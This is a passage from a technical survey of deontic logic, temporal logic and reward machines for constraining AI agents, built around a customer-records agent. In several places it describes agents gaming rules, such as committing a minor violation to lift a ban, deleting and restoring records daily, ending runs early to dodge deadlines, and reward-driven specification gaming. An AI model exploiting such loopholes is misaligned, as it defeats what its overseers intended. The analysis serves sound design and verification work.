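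Parent and Benzmüller distinguish two definitions of "best", which can differ when some worlds are incomparable. A p-world is maximal if no p-world is strictly better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every p-world. Suppose the agent could restore a deleted record from a backup or ask the customer to supply the details again, and the company has never decided which is better. Both repairs are maximal, so under the first definition the agent ought to do one or the other. Neither is optimal, so under the second definition there are no best worlds with a deletion. In Åqvist's system E, the weakest of these logics, every obligation given d is then trivially true. A stronger system, F, rules out rankings that leave no best worlds.

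Critics object that O(p|p) is true for every p, so that given a murder, there ought to be a murder. Prakken and Sergot find this harmless if we read it literally, as a statement that the best worlds with a murder contain a murder. No agent could violate such an obligation. But the formula becomes dangerous when a program turns conditional obligations into instructions.

### Factual and deontic detachment

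To act, the records agent needs to get from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one, a step that logicians call detachment. There are two rules for it:

- **Factual detachment:** from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- **Deontic detachment:** from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

The ranking supports deontic detachment but not factual detachment. If all the best worlds are p-worlds, and q is true in the best p-worlds, then q is true in all the best worlds, so N1 and N4 in the table give O¬r. Factual detachment fails when the agent has deleted a record, because d and O(r|d) are then both true but Or is false. A program that passed on only the unconditional obligations would instruct the agent not to restore the record it had just deleted.

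If we add factual detachment, Chisholm's conflict returns, because we can derive Or as well as O¬r. O(d|d) also becomes a problem, because together with d it yields Od. It would follow that the agent ought to have made the unapproved deletion, and by the same argument that everything that happens ought to happen.

Azizah al-Hibri developed a logic with factual detachment but not deontic detachment. Loewer and Belzer object that it is wrong about the time before Arabella has failed, when she ought to buy the ticket and ought to call. They keep both kinds of detachment by dating obligations and letting a fact trigger an obligation only when the fact is settled. In Prakken and Sergot's version, Oq follows from O(q|p) if p is necessarily true, meaning that nothing can now change it. This suits N2 well, because once the deletion is final, only the two worlds with a deletion remain, and restoring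 the record is unconditionally obligatory.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones count an agent's decisions among the settled facts. In their logic, someone who has decided to break a promise has an "actual" obligation to apologise and an "ideal" obligation to keep the promise and not apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that nobody can satisfy both obligations, and that it is unclear which one should guide action. Prakken and Sergot insist that the original obligation still holds when its violation is treated as settled. Their view is much safer for a machine, because if the records agent could treat its own plan to delete a record as settled, it could plan as if N2 were the only norm that mattered. A designer should make N2 take effect only when the database reports a completed deletion, whatever the agent intends.

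### Violations and exceptions

It is tempting to treat a contrary-to-duty norm as an exception, so that N2 switches N1 off. Prakken and Sergot use another set of cottage rules to show why this is a mistake:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

A seaside owner with a fence has done nothing wrong, because rule 3 defeats rule 1. An inland owner with a white fence obeys rule 2 but still violates rule 1 and owes any fine for doing so. If rule 2 defeated rule 1, the inland owner would owe nothing. Similarly, N3 defeats N1 for duplicates, while N2 leaves N1 in force.

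Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, encode the fence rules in answer set programming, which searches for the solutions that break the fewest or least important constraints. They had to attach the seaside exception to rule 2 as well as rule 1, because otherwise an owner by the sea would have to paint a legal fence. A company could make the same mistake by writing N3 as an exception to N1 alone, and its agent would then restore every duplicate it deleted.

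*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) gives a test that a program could apply to decide whether one conditional obligation overrides another. The first overrides the second if they require incompatible things, the first has the more specific condition, and it is possible to meet that condition while obeying the second. "If you kill, kill gently" fails the last part of the test because nobody can kill while obeying "Do not kill", so it is a contrary-to-duty obligation. "If you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers" does override "Do not eat with your fingers", because someone served asparagus could still use a fork.

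Ranking worlds only by how good they are gives the wrong result in the asparagus example. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but everyone does in the best of the worlds with asparagus, then the best worlds contain no asparagus, so being served it is forbidden. John Horty has long raised this objection. Parent answers it with two rankings, one for how good a world is and one for how normal it is, so that asparagus can be unusual without being wrong. Someone then has to specify what is normal as well as what is obligatory.

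### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took a different approach in 2000. In their input/output logic, a norm is a pair (condition, conclusion) that is neither true nor false. The facts go in, the norms whose conditions are met produce their conclusions, and the output consists of those conclusions and whatever follows from them. With ⊤ for a condition that always holds, the rulebook is:

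- N1: (⊤, ¬d)
- N2: (d, r)
- N4: (¬d, ¬r)

If the input is d, N1 produces ¬d and N2 produces r. Some versions feed the output back in, which amounts to deontic detachment. In those versions, N1's output triggers N4, which produces ¬r, so the output is inconsistent.

Constrained input/output logic, a version from 2001, removes no more norms than it must to make the output consistent with the input. Here it must remove N1, because ¬d contradicts the fact that the agent has deleted the record. Nothing then triggers N4, so the output is r, which means the agent ought to restore the record.

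This is the right instruction, and O(p|p) is no longer a law, so d does not become obligatory. But the output loses N1 as soon as the agent violates it. A checker that read only the output would find a duty to restore the record but no sign of wrongdoing, so it needs the original list to detect the violation.

The result also depends on how the company divides its rules. Let e be "the agent emails customer data to an outsider", and suppose the company also forbids e. If this is a separate norm, (⊤, ¬e), it remains after an unapproved deletion. Combining it with N1 as (⊤, ¬d ∧ ¬e) is equivalent until the agent breaks one of the rules, but then an unapproved deletion removes the whole norm, and no norm forbids the email.

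### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic also starts from an explicit list of norms, but it adds priorities between them and chains of compensation. A conclusion holds if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is weaker. A chain, written with ⊗, lists what the agent must do, then what it must do if it fails, and so on. With u for "the record is a duplicate", the company could write:

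- R1: ⇒ O: ¬d ⊗ r
- R2: u ⇒ P: d, where R2 is stronger than R1

R1 combines N1 and N2. The logic always starts with the first link. It moves to the second only if it has derived the first obligation and the facts show that the agent violated it. For an ordinary record, it derives O¬d. If the agent deletes the record, the logic also derives Or and keeps O¬d to mark the violation. For a duplicate, R2 defeats the prohibition, so deleting it violates nothing and creates no obligation to restore it. The records agent's three norms thus have the effect the company intended, without anyone rewriting N1.

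Since O¬d and Or now both hold, SDL's rules would combine them into O(¬d ∧ r), an obligation to leave the record alone and restore it. Prakken and Sergot call this result the pragmatic oddity. For example, someone who breaks a promise would have a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, use defeasible deontic logic to block it by joining two obligations only if neither depends on a violation of the other. This condition may be too strict. Won describes a father who ought to look after his child and, if he does not, ought to hire a nanny, and it sounds fine to say that he ought to do both.

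The main drawback of this logic is its limited expressive power. In its usual form, each link of a chain is a simple fact or its negation, so "archive the record or delete it" cannot be a link, and the logic does not derive the further consequences of an obligation as RM does. Rule authors also have to supply the priorities. Chains are also finite. R1 has no third link, so if the agent fails to restore the record, nothing further is required unless someone adds one.

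A chain can also seem to permit violations as long as the agent compensates for them. An agent that deletes and restores a hundred records a day violates N1 a hundred times and compensates each time. If the company's checker accepts any trace that reaches a satisfied link, the agent may delete any record as long as it restores it by evening. Customers would lose access to their records during the day, which the company did not want.

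### The CTD Trilemma

Many philosophers thought that rankings had dealt with Chisholm's paradox. Won argues that they avoid the contradiction but still misdescribe Jones's predicament. In one of Won's cases, Jones has a duty to help, perhaps because he is a firefighter, and has missed the last train that would get him there in time. A good account of this case should meet three requirements:

- **Violation:** Jones's duty to go still holds, and he has violated it.
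- **New obligation:** because he is not going, he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.
- **No tension:** these obligations do not leave him with a conflict.

Won's CTD (contrary-to-duty) Trilemma is that a ranking-based semantics can meet any two of these but not all three. If the actual world need not be among the best, then Oh and ¬h can both be true, but the new obligation O¬t does not follow. If the actual world always counts as one of the best, O¬t does follow, but then Oh implies that Jones goes, so he cannot violate it. A system with factual but not deontic detachment could make Oh and O¬t both true, but then Jones goes without telling anyone in all the best worlds, although sentence 2 requires him to tell them if he goes.

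Prakken and Sergot's earlier work provides a basis for a reply. Once it is settled that Jones cannot arrive in time, their restricted factual detachment gives O¬t. The duty to go no longer holds, but a logic with dates can still record that it held this morning and that Jones violated it. Won answers temporal solutions in general with the cottage example, where the rule against dogs applies now, whether or not anyone can remove the dog. That seems to me to describe the cottage rules correctly, but the temporal reply may be good enough for an agent with a reliable dated log.

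Won's own solution is to distinguish two uses of "ought". A normative rule, such as "Keep your promises", ranks the options and still holds after it is violated. A normative judgement picks out the best option that is still open. Jones's duty to go is a rule, and "Jones ought not to tell them" is a judgement, so they do not conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Carmo and Jones's approach because "ought" does not seem to have two meanings. That objection might apply to Won's solution too, but an engineer can use a separate symbol for each use. On Won's account, the judgement guides action. For the records agent, N1 would stay on the list of rules, and the agent would work out the judgement "Restore record 4,512 now" from that list and the facts.

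Saint-Croix and Thomason doubt that one theory can resolve all of Chisholm's paradox. In *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, they argue that it has gone unsolved for decades because it poses several separate problems.

### After the first violation

Suppose there is no N2 and the agent deletes a record without approval. The trace violates N1 whether or not the agent later restores the record. If the agent's task is to close requests, restoring the record takes time and doesn't help with the task, so the agent will probably leave it deleted.

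After a violation, the logic may also fail to preserve the agent's other obligations. Prakken and Sergot imagine someone who ought to attend a neighbour's birthday party and later pay their taxes. They miss the party. None of the futures that were ideal beforehand is still possible, so the logic needs a new set of ideal futures, and the semantics does not guarantee that the person pays their taxes in them. The ban on emailing customer data has the same weakness. O¬e means that the agent sends no such email in the best worlds, but this does not imply O(¬e|d), because the agent could send one in the best worlds with an unapproved deletion. Even system G, which is stronger than E and F, guarantees only that obligations carry over into permitted circumstances, and an unapproved deletion is not permitted.

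Ranking worlds by the number of norms they violate, as in the table above, fixes this example. A world with a deletion and an email violates more norms than the same world without the email, so the email remains forbidden. But a simple count gives one wrongly deleted record the same weight as one leaked database, so the company will want to weight the norms, which means choosing numbers again. Claßen and Delgrande show how an agent could use a ranking once it has one. They use norms to rank the situations the agent can still reach, and the agent plans towards the best of them. After the deletion, every reachable situation includes the deletion, so the agent aims for one in which it restores the record.

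An agent whose rules stop applying after a violation also has a reason to commit one. If sending a banned email would earn a large reward, and one unapproved deletion would lift the ban, the agent can delete an unimportant record first. Stating the rules exactly does not prevent this, because the agent is exploiting what they imply. The same problem can arise when a designer joins all the rules with "and" into one temporal formula, because a single violation can make the whole formula permanently false. The penalties used in training determine whether an agent learns to make repairs after a violation at all. Designers still often put off specifying what an agent must do after a violation. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) presents a logic of actions that create obligations, with smart legal contracts as a planned use, but leaves violations and the duties they trigger to future work.

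## Linear temporal logic and the problem of expressing obligation

N2 gives the records agent until the end of the day to restore a record. The formulas so far omit this deadline, but linear temporal logic (LTL) can express it. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and roboticists now also use it to describe tasks. LTL has no symbol for "ought", and researchers disagree about whether it can express norms without one.

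### Syntax and semantics

LTL adds to propositional logic a few operators that refer to later steps of a trace:

- **Xφ** ("next"): φ is true at the next step.
- **Fφ** ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- **Gφ** ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.
- **φ U ψ** ("until"): ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that.
- **φ W ψ** ("weak until"): either φ U ψ is true or φ is always true.

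F no longer stands for "forbidden" here. Only X and U are essential, because they can define F and G. Fφ is short for ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, and Gφ is short for ¬F¬φ.

Truth is defined at each step of a trace, with steps numbered from 0. A basic proposition is true at step i if the labelling function assigns it to that step. Xφ is true at i if φ is true at i + 1. φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The drone's direct route to the hospital satisfies F hospital but not G¬playground, while its detour satisfies both.

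LTL formulas are evaluated on infinite traces, but most agents' tasks end. LTLf uses the same syntax but evaluates formulas on finite traces. G, F and U then cover only the steps up to the last one, where Xφ is false whatever φ is. This can change a formula's meaning a lot. Suppose a company wants its agent to back up a database repeatedly, and an engineer writes GFb, where b is "the agent backs up the database". The formula requires infinitely many backups on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace a single backup at the last step is enough, because that backup is still to come at every earlier step.

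### Obligations as formulas

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) distinguishes maintenance obligations, which an agent must meet at every moment while they are in force, from achievement obligations, which it must meet at least once in that period. We can add punctual obligations, which it must meet at one particular moment. In the formulas below, q is the event that triggers the obligation, p is what the agent must do, and s is the event that ends the period.

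| Type | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punctual | G(q → Xp) | When a customer asks for a human, the agent transfers the call at the next step |
| Maintenance | G(q → (p W s)) | From the start of an audit until its end, the agent leaves the log unchanged |
| Achievement | G(q → (¬s U p)) | When a customer requests their data, the agent sends it before the month is out |

N1 is a maintenance obligation that is always in force, and N2 is an achievement obligation. As before, let d be "the agent deletes a customer record without approval" and r be "the agent restores the record". Let c be "the day closes". Then:

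- N1: G¬d
- N2: G(d → (¬c U r))

Each of these is a compliance specification, a formula that is true of exactly the traces that comply with a norm. Its negation is a violation specification, true of exactly the traces that violate the norm. The violation specification is Fd for N1 and F(d ∧ ¬(¬c U r)) for N2.

The formula for N2 is flawed because d and r do not identify the record. If the agent deletes twenty records in the morning and restores one in the afternoon, the formula is true. A correct version needs a separate pair of propositions for every record, or a richer logic that can refer to individual records.

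N2 is also true of any trace in which the agent never deletes a record without approval. This is vacuous satisfaction, where a conditional rule is true because its condition never arises. It is harmless here, since nobody wants the agent to delete records just to restore them. But an agent that logs no complaints also satisfies a rule that it must answer every complaint within an hour of logging it. A checker can detect this by testing a second formula, Fq, which is true if the condition ever arises, but someone then has to decide whether the condition's absence is suspicious.

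### Safety, liveness and automata

N1 is a safety property because any trace that violates it does so at a definite step, after which nothing can make the trace compliant. A liveness property, such as Fr, the duty to restore the record eventually, is one that the agent can still satisfy after any finite beginning. The distinction matters for checking because a program can look for violations of a safety property by searching for finite counterexamples, as Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues note in *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*.

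Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), describe a monitor that reads a trace as it unfolds and returns one of three verdicts. The norm is satisfied if every continuation would satisfy it, violated if no continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. If N2 had no deadline, its formula would be G(d → Fr), and the verdict would always be inconclusive. An agent could keep postponing the restoration of the record until tomorrow, and the monitor would never report a violation.

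A program usually checks a formula by translating it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the trace one step at a time. The automaton for N2 needs three states and starts in the Clear state.

| State | The step contains r | The step contains c but not r | The step contains neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Clear | Violated if it contains d, otherwise Clear | Owing if it contains d, otherwise Clear |
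| Owing | Clear | Violated | Owing |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A finite trace satisfies N2 if the automaton ends in Clear. An infinite trace satisfies N2 if the automaton is in Clear infinitely often. As the table shows, one restoration can make up for twenty deletions because the automaton's state records whether the agent owes a restoration but not how many it owes.

If a run stops at noon with the automaton in Owing, the agent has violated N2 under the formula above, although it still had the afternoon to comply. With W instead of U, the same run would comply, so an agent that controls when its run ends could delete a record and stop without violating N2. The two versions are equivalent on an infinite trace in which every day closes, so an engineer who tested only long runs might not notice the difference.

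The standard way to train an agent on such a formula is to combine the automaton with the MDP. Each state of the combined model is a pair, such as (this database, Owing), so the policy can act differently when the agent owes a restoration. Engineers can also attach rewards to the automaton, as reward machines do. The size of a three-verdict monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Model checking, which tests whether every run of a system satisfies a formula, takes time exponential in the length of the formula but linear in the size of the system.

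### How trained people misread LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. They surveyed 90 students to find questions that exposed misunderstandings. They then put some of these questions to 57 other students on the same logic course, 29 researchers (most of whom worked in formal methods), and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

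| Group | Wrong when writing LTL from English | Wrong when explaining LTL in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

These figures probably overstate how often an engineer would get an ordinary rule wrong, because the experimenters favoured questions that had already caused trouble. They also asked the group of 57 to check only the syntax of their formulas, whereas an engineer can use a tool to test what a formula means. Still, more than a quarter of the researchers' formulas were wrong, and anyone specifying norms this way has to write formulas too.

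The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G. An engineer who makes this mistake with N1 writes ¬d, which is true if the agent deletes nothing at step 0, even if it deletes the whole database at step 1. Four of the researchers made the opposite mistake when reading formulas and took one of the form p → XXXp for a standing rule, although it applies only at the first step.

Many people also confuse U with W. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud showed signs of believing that x U y can be true even if y never happens. Others thought that x must become false when y becomes true. Some participants assumed that things stay as they are unless a formula mentions a change. Someone who assumes this might require the agent to eventually encrypt a file but forget to require that it stay encrypted.

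*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended this catalogue of errors to finite traces, and *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) turned such errors into teaching material. Each wrong formula still has an exact meaning, which a program will enforce exactly.

### The Privacy Act paradox

Governatori argues that LTL may be unsuitable for norms even when nobody misunderstands it. His example is a fictional Privacy Act based on Australian law:

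1. Collecting personal information is forbidden unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A firm with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses it for collecting the personal information. This excuse does not amount to permission, because a firm with permission would not need an excuse. Section 3 therefore prohibits the firm from collecting medical information, and the firm has broken the law. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, who all agreed with this verdict.

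He formalises the Act by reading "obligatory" as "always true", so a ban on collecting personal information becomes G¬personal. SDL defines permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, and ¬G¬personal is equivalent to F personal, so "permitted" becomes "eventually true". To state section 2, he needs a formula for a violation of section 1. The obvious candidate, G¬personal ∧ personal, is a contradiction, so any rule that has it as a condition is vacuously true.

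He gets around this with a temporal version of ⊗, the symbol for compensation in defeasible deontic logic. φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ is always true, or if φ is false at some step and ψ is true at that step or later. His four formulas, which we can call PA1 to PA4, are:

- PA1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- PA2: order → F personal
- PA3: G¬personal → G¬medical
- PA4: F personal → F medical

The firm's trace is:

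{personal, medical}, {destroy}, ∅, ∅, …

At the first step, PA1 is true because the firm destroys the personal information after collecting it. PA2 is vacuously true because there is no court order, and PA3 is vacuously true because the firm does collect personal information. PA4 is true because the firm collects both kinds. All four are also true at every later step, so the firm counts as compliant under the formulas even though its conduct was illegal.

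The fault lies mainly in PA3. Section 3 applies when the firm is *forbidden* to collect personal information, but PA3 applies when the firm never *does* collect it. Violating the ban on collecting personal information therefore lifts the ban on collecting medical records. A firm that wanted medical records could collect one worthless item of personal information, destroy it, and then collect as many medical records as it liked.

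The formulas also classify some legal conduct as a violation. A firm that obtains a court order and decides not to use it violates PA2, and one that uses the order to collect only personal information violates PA4. Governatori notices that PA3 and PA4 together make F personal and F medical equivalent, but considers this harmless for his purposes.

Governatori concedes that he has shown only that "a particular formalisation" fails, not that LTL cannot represent the Act. He also agrees that F is a poor symbol for permission, since it is the natural way to write an achievement obligation. But he argues that F is the obvious choice if a permission is the lack of a contrary obligation, and that a formalism without permissions could not represent most real laws. He says that the paradox is also easy to reproduce in SDL, and he conjectures that it affects any logic in which an act is permitted if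 it occurs in some more or less legal state, because a fully compensated violation leads to such a state.

### Marking violations

Alechina, Dastani and Logan reply that "permitted" and "will eventually happen" simply have different meanings, so the translation was bound to fail. They use LTL only to sort traces by whether they comply with the Act:

- **Fully compliant:** G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
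- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- **Violating:** F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

Every trace falls into exactly one class. Governatori's firm collected medical information without a court order, so its trace is a violation, as the lawyers said. However, F destroy sets no deadline, so a firm could put off destroying the data indefinitely. Alechina, Dastani and Logan acknowledge that a real law would set a time limit.

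Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He considered listing the traces that comply and deriving the formulas from them, but called this useless for two reasons. People would have to do all the legal reasoning before they could write the formulas, and a system would always pass a check against formulas derived from its own traces. The second objection does not apply here. Alechina, Dastani and Logan derived their formulas from the Act, not from any firm's behaviour, so a firm can fail the check.

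The complaint about legal reasoning is fair. Section 3 does not mention court orders, so someone had to work out that collecting medical information without an order is illegal. If the legislature later allowed firms to collect personal information with the customer's consent, someone would have to change every formula that mentions an order.

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni automate much of this work. They first prove that what Governatori attempted is impossible. Suppose an LTL formula θ means "p is obligatory when q" and is true of exactly the traces that comply. Then ¬θ should mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so ¬θ must be true of every trace. But if compliance is possible, θ is true of at least one trace, so θ and ¬θ would both be true of that trace.

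The proof works because it requires the negation of θ to express the absence of a norm. A compliance specification such as G(q → p) fails this requirement because its negation means that the agent violated the norm. LTL can therefore express whether an agent complied with a norm, but not whether the norm exists.

The rules have to be written in another language, and Neufeld and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic. Their algorithm goes through every set of labels that a state could have. For each set, a theorem prover derives the agent's obligations and checks whether the agent meets them. The algorithm then writes an LTL formula that keeps the agent out of every state in which it would violate an obligation. With 20 labels there are about a million sets, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training. Exceptions such as N3 need no special treatment, since the theorem prover already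 handles them.

### A duty that erases its remedy

The algorithm fails on contrary-to-duty norms because G¬p entails G(p → q). If p is false at every step, then p → q is true at every step. The conjunction of the two formulas is therefore equivalent to G¬p alone.

For the records agent, joining N1 and N2 gives:

G¬d ∧ G(d → (¬c U r))

This is equivalent to G¬d, so N2 adds nothing, just as it added nothing in SDL when the company wrote it as O(d → r). After one unapproved deletion, the whole formula is false for the rest of the run, so an agent trained only to make it true has no incentive to restore the record.

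Neufeld and colleagues call this standard full compliance and compare it with weak compliance. A trace is weakly compliant if, whenever the agent violates a norm, it obeys the norm that applies to that violation. Under weak compliance, it is usually the primary duty that disappears. For the records agent, only G(d → (¬c U r)) would remain, so prompt restoration would again excuse any deletion. This may be acceptable under the Privacy Act, where destroying the information is a legal defence. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the norm "if you kill, kill gently" does not permit killing gently.

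They tested these ideas on a game in which a merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market on the far side. The merchant earns reward for extracting resources, picking them up and delivering them. Some areas contain bandits, and the merchant can fight them, try to escape or hand over its goods. The tool for enforcing the formulas was still under development, so they picked the most rewarding compliant paths by hand. The test therefore shows what the formulas allow, but not how a learning agent would behave under them.

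In one version, the merchant had to be environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counted as deforestation, with an exception for a merchant carrying none. The best compliant path brought exactly one piece of wood to market, but in a mild case of specification gaming, the merchant kept felling trees and leaving the wood on the ground because felling still earned a small reward.

The experimenters then added a rule that felling a tree also counts as deforestation. The merchant stopped, but the new formula was too broad. LTL can refer to an action here only through the labels before and after it, so the formula described felling a tree as "at a tree now, at wood next". A merchant that stepped from a tree into a cell already containing wood would match the same description, so the formula would sometimes forbid that move.

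The other version required the merchant to be a pacifist. It had to stay out of dangerous areas or, if it was in one, negotiate by handing over its goods. Under full compliance, the formula reduced to G¬at_danger, and the merchant could not leave home because every route began with a dangerous area. Under weak compliance, the best path went through both dangerous areas, including one the merchant could have avoided. Read literally, the formula also required the merchant to have goods in its bag when it entered a dangerous area and none at the next step, so a merchant that entered one with an empty bag would violate it.

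Neufeld and colleagues also ran the game with a supervisor that applies the deontic rules at each step the agent takes. The merchant then avoided danger when possible and negotiated otherwise. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) therefore blames the limits of LTL as a logic for normative reasoning.

The problem may come only from trying to express a whole rulebook in one formula. If the company keeps a separate violation specification for each norm, a program can still distinguish a deletion that the agent repaired from one that it did not. Alechina, Dastani and Logan go further and define a violation at a particular step, using operators that refer to the past. In their approach, the agent violates N2 when the day closes and a record deleted that day has not been restored. A program can then record each violation as it happens and continue checking.

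This keeps the information the agent needs, but LTL does not determine what the agent should do with it, so someone still has to rank the violations.

### Expected Act Utilitarian logic

Another approach puts an "ought" in front of the temporal formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas think LTL cannot distinguish how an agent behaves from how it should behave. Their Expected Act Utilitarian logic describes behaviour in the probabilistic temporal logic PCTL, where the requirement that their drone avoid a playground with at least 75% probability becomes P≥0.75[G¬playground]. They then add operators for agency and obligation.

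An action guarantees φ if φ is true in every future that the action leaves open. The quality of an action K is:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × max Q(K′)

The sum is over the moments m′ that K could lead to, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available at each m′. Q(K) is the utility the agent can expect if it takes K and acts as well as possible afterwards. An action is optimal if no available action has a higher quality. An agent ought to see to it that φ if and only if every optimal action guarantees φ. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a version for whole policies, under which the agent ought to ensure φ if φ is true of every future that could result from any optimal policy.

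Obligations in this logic follow from the reward, so a poorly designed reward can produce obligations that the designer did not intend. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it was maximising its reward. If every optimal policy flips the block, then in this logic the arm ought to flip it. Likewise, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground under its original reward, because its best policy is to fly over it. The logic is therefore better suited to diagnosis. A designer can use it to check, before deployment, whether a reward gives the agent the intended obligations.

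The algorithm that answers this question computes an optimal policy, deletes every action that policy does not use, and passes the remaining model to a standard probabilistic model checker. On a model of a pole balanced on a cart, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, it took about 25 seconds or less to check an obligation. The algorithm breaks ties to keep only one optimal policy, although the definition refers to all of them, so it could report an obligation that an equally good policy would violate.

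Contrary-to-duty obligations cause no contradiction, because the logic evaluates the agent's obligations from its current state. In one test, the experimenters gave the drone a high reward for reaching a checkpoint, so that it ought to go there. They then forced it north, towards the playground, and verified that it now ought to return to the start and try again. But this duty also depends on the reward. The records agent would have a duty to restore a deleted record only if restoring it were part of the best policy from then on.

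When a reward does not yield the desired obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy instead of the reward. They adjust the probability of each action in each state until the formula inside the "ought" is true. Their most successful method makes the changes that most quickly raise the chance of avoiding the playground whenever that chance is below 75%, and otherwise makes those that most quickly raise the reward.

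The drone's expected utility was 142 before the designers imposed the obligation. The alternating method reduced it to almost 120 and kept the chance of avoiding the playground around 75%. A method that optimized both at once raised that chance to nearly 100%, but utility fell to just under 110. The designers set the 75% threshold to allow for the wind, but a carefully flown drone could have avoided the playground 99.8% of the time. The alternating method used nearly all of the remaining tolerance, which was meant for accidents, to take shortcuts that earned more reward. The resulting policy still satisfied the formula.

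The experimenters also tried the method on 24 random grids where the agent did not know the rewards in advance. The agent had to have a more than 75% chance of avoiding coins worth 5 points each. During training, a program called a shield blocked forbidden moves. When tested without the shield, agents trained with the alternating method came close to the threshold. Agents trained on reward alone behind the shield had less than a 20% chance of complying on average, because they had never learned to avoid the coins.

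Makarova and Abbas instead start with a policy that satisfies the formula. Their algorithm goes through the states one by one and replaces an action only if the new one increases utility and keeps the probability of satisfying the formula high enough. They prove that this process ends at a policy that no single permissible change can improve, but a much better policy may exist. On a model with only six states, the algorithm stopped at a utility of 26.03, while the best compliant policy had a utility of 78.71. Random exploration helped, but on a harder formula it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

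They also acknowledge a circularity in the theory. If obligations come from maximising utility, a norm that conflicts with the agent's mission must come from a second, hidden reward. That reward may have to assign utility to whole histories, which would require a criterion for deciding which histories get more. The natural way to state such a criterion is a logical formula, which is what the utility was supposed to explain. Makarova and Abbas work with the formula directly and never write down the hidden reward. In practice, the deontic operator plays little part in either group's training methods. The policy is constrained by the temporal formula inside the operator, which a person has chosen.

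One of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's experiments shows that such a policy may also lack the memory it needs. They relaxed the drone's obligation to let it fly over the playground if it visited a checkpoint, where someone would inspect its cargo. The best policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected utility of less than 40, far worse than avoiding the playground. The drone chose its actions by location alone, so it could not change its route after the inspection. If it had remembered passing the checkpoint, it could have taken the short way to the hospital, and visiting the checkpoint would have been the better plan.

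## Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads which labels are true at each step and outputs a reward. It gives an agent the kind of memory that the drone lacked in the checkpoint experiment, so the same action can earn different amounts depending on what happened earlier. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2018 and give the fullest account of it in *Reward Machines* (2020).

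### States, transitions and rewards

A simple reward machine has five parts:

- **U**, a finite set of states
- **u₀**, the initial state
- **F**, a set of terminal states, which end the run
- **δᵤ**, a function that takes the current state and the set of propositions true at this step, and gives the next state
- **δᵣ**, a function that takes the same two inputs and gives a number, the reward

In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over the environment's states and actions. The reward can then depend on details that the labels leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

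Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, the run ends with a reward of 1. If the robot steps on a decoration in either state, the run ends with no reward.

The robot therefore gets a reward of 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 for entering without it. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. When the state is just the robot's location, this reward also depends on the past, so it is not Markovian.

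The reward becomes Markovian if we pair each environment state s with a machine state u. Let L be the labelling function. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, the machine moves from u to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the agent receives δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The next machine state and the reward depend only on the current pair, the action and s′, so the pairs form an ordinary MDP. The same construction, without rewards, lets an agent track whether it owes a restoration under N2. An office with 100 cells becomes an MDP with 200 pairs, plus those in which the run has ended, and any standard learning algorithm can solve it.

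### Learning from experiences the agent did not have

Q-learning, one such algorithm, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in the pair (s, u) and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where r is the reward the agent just received and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

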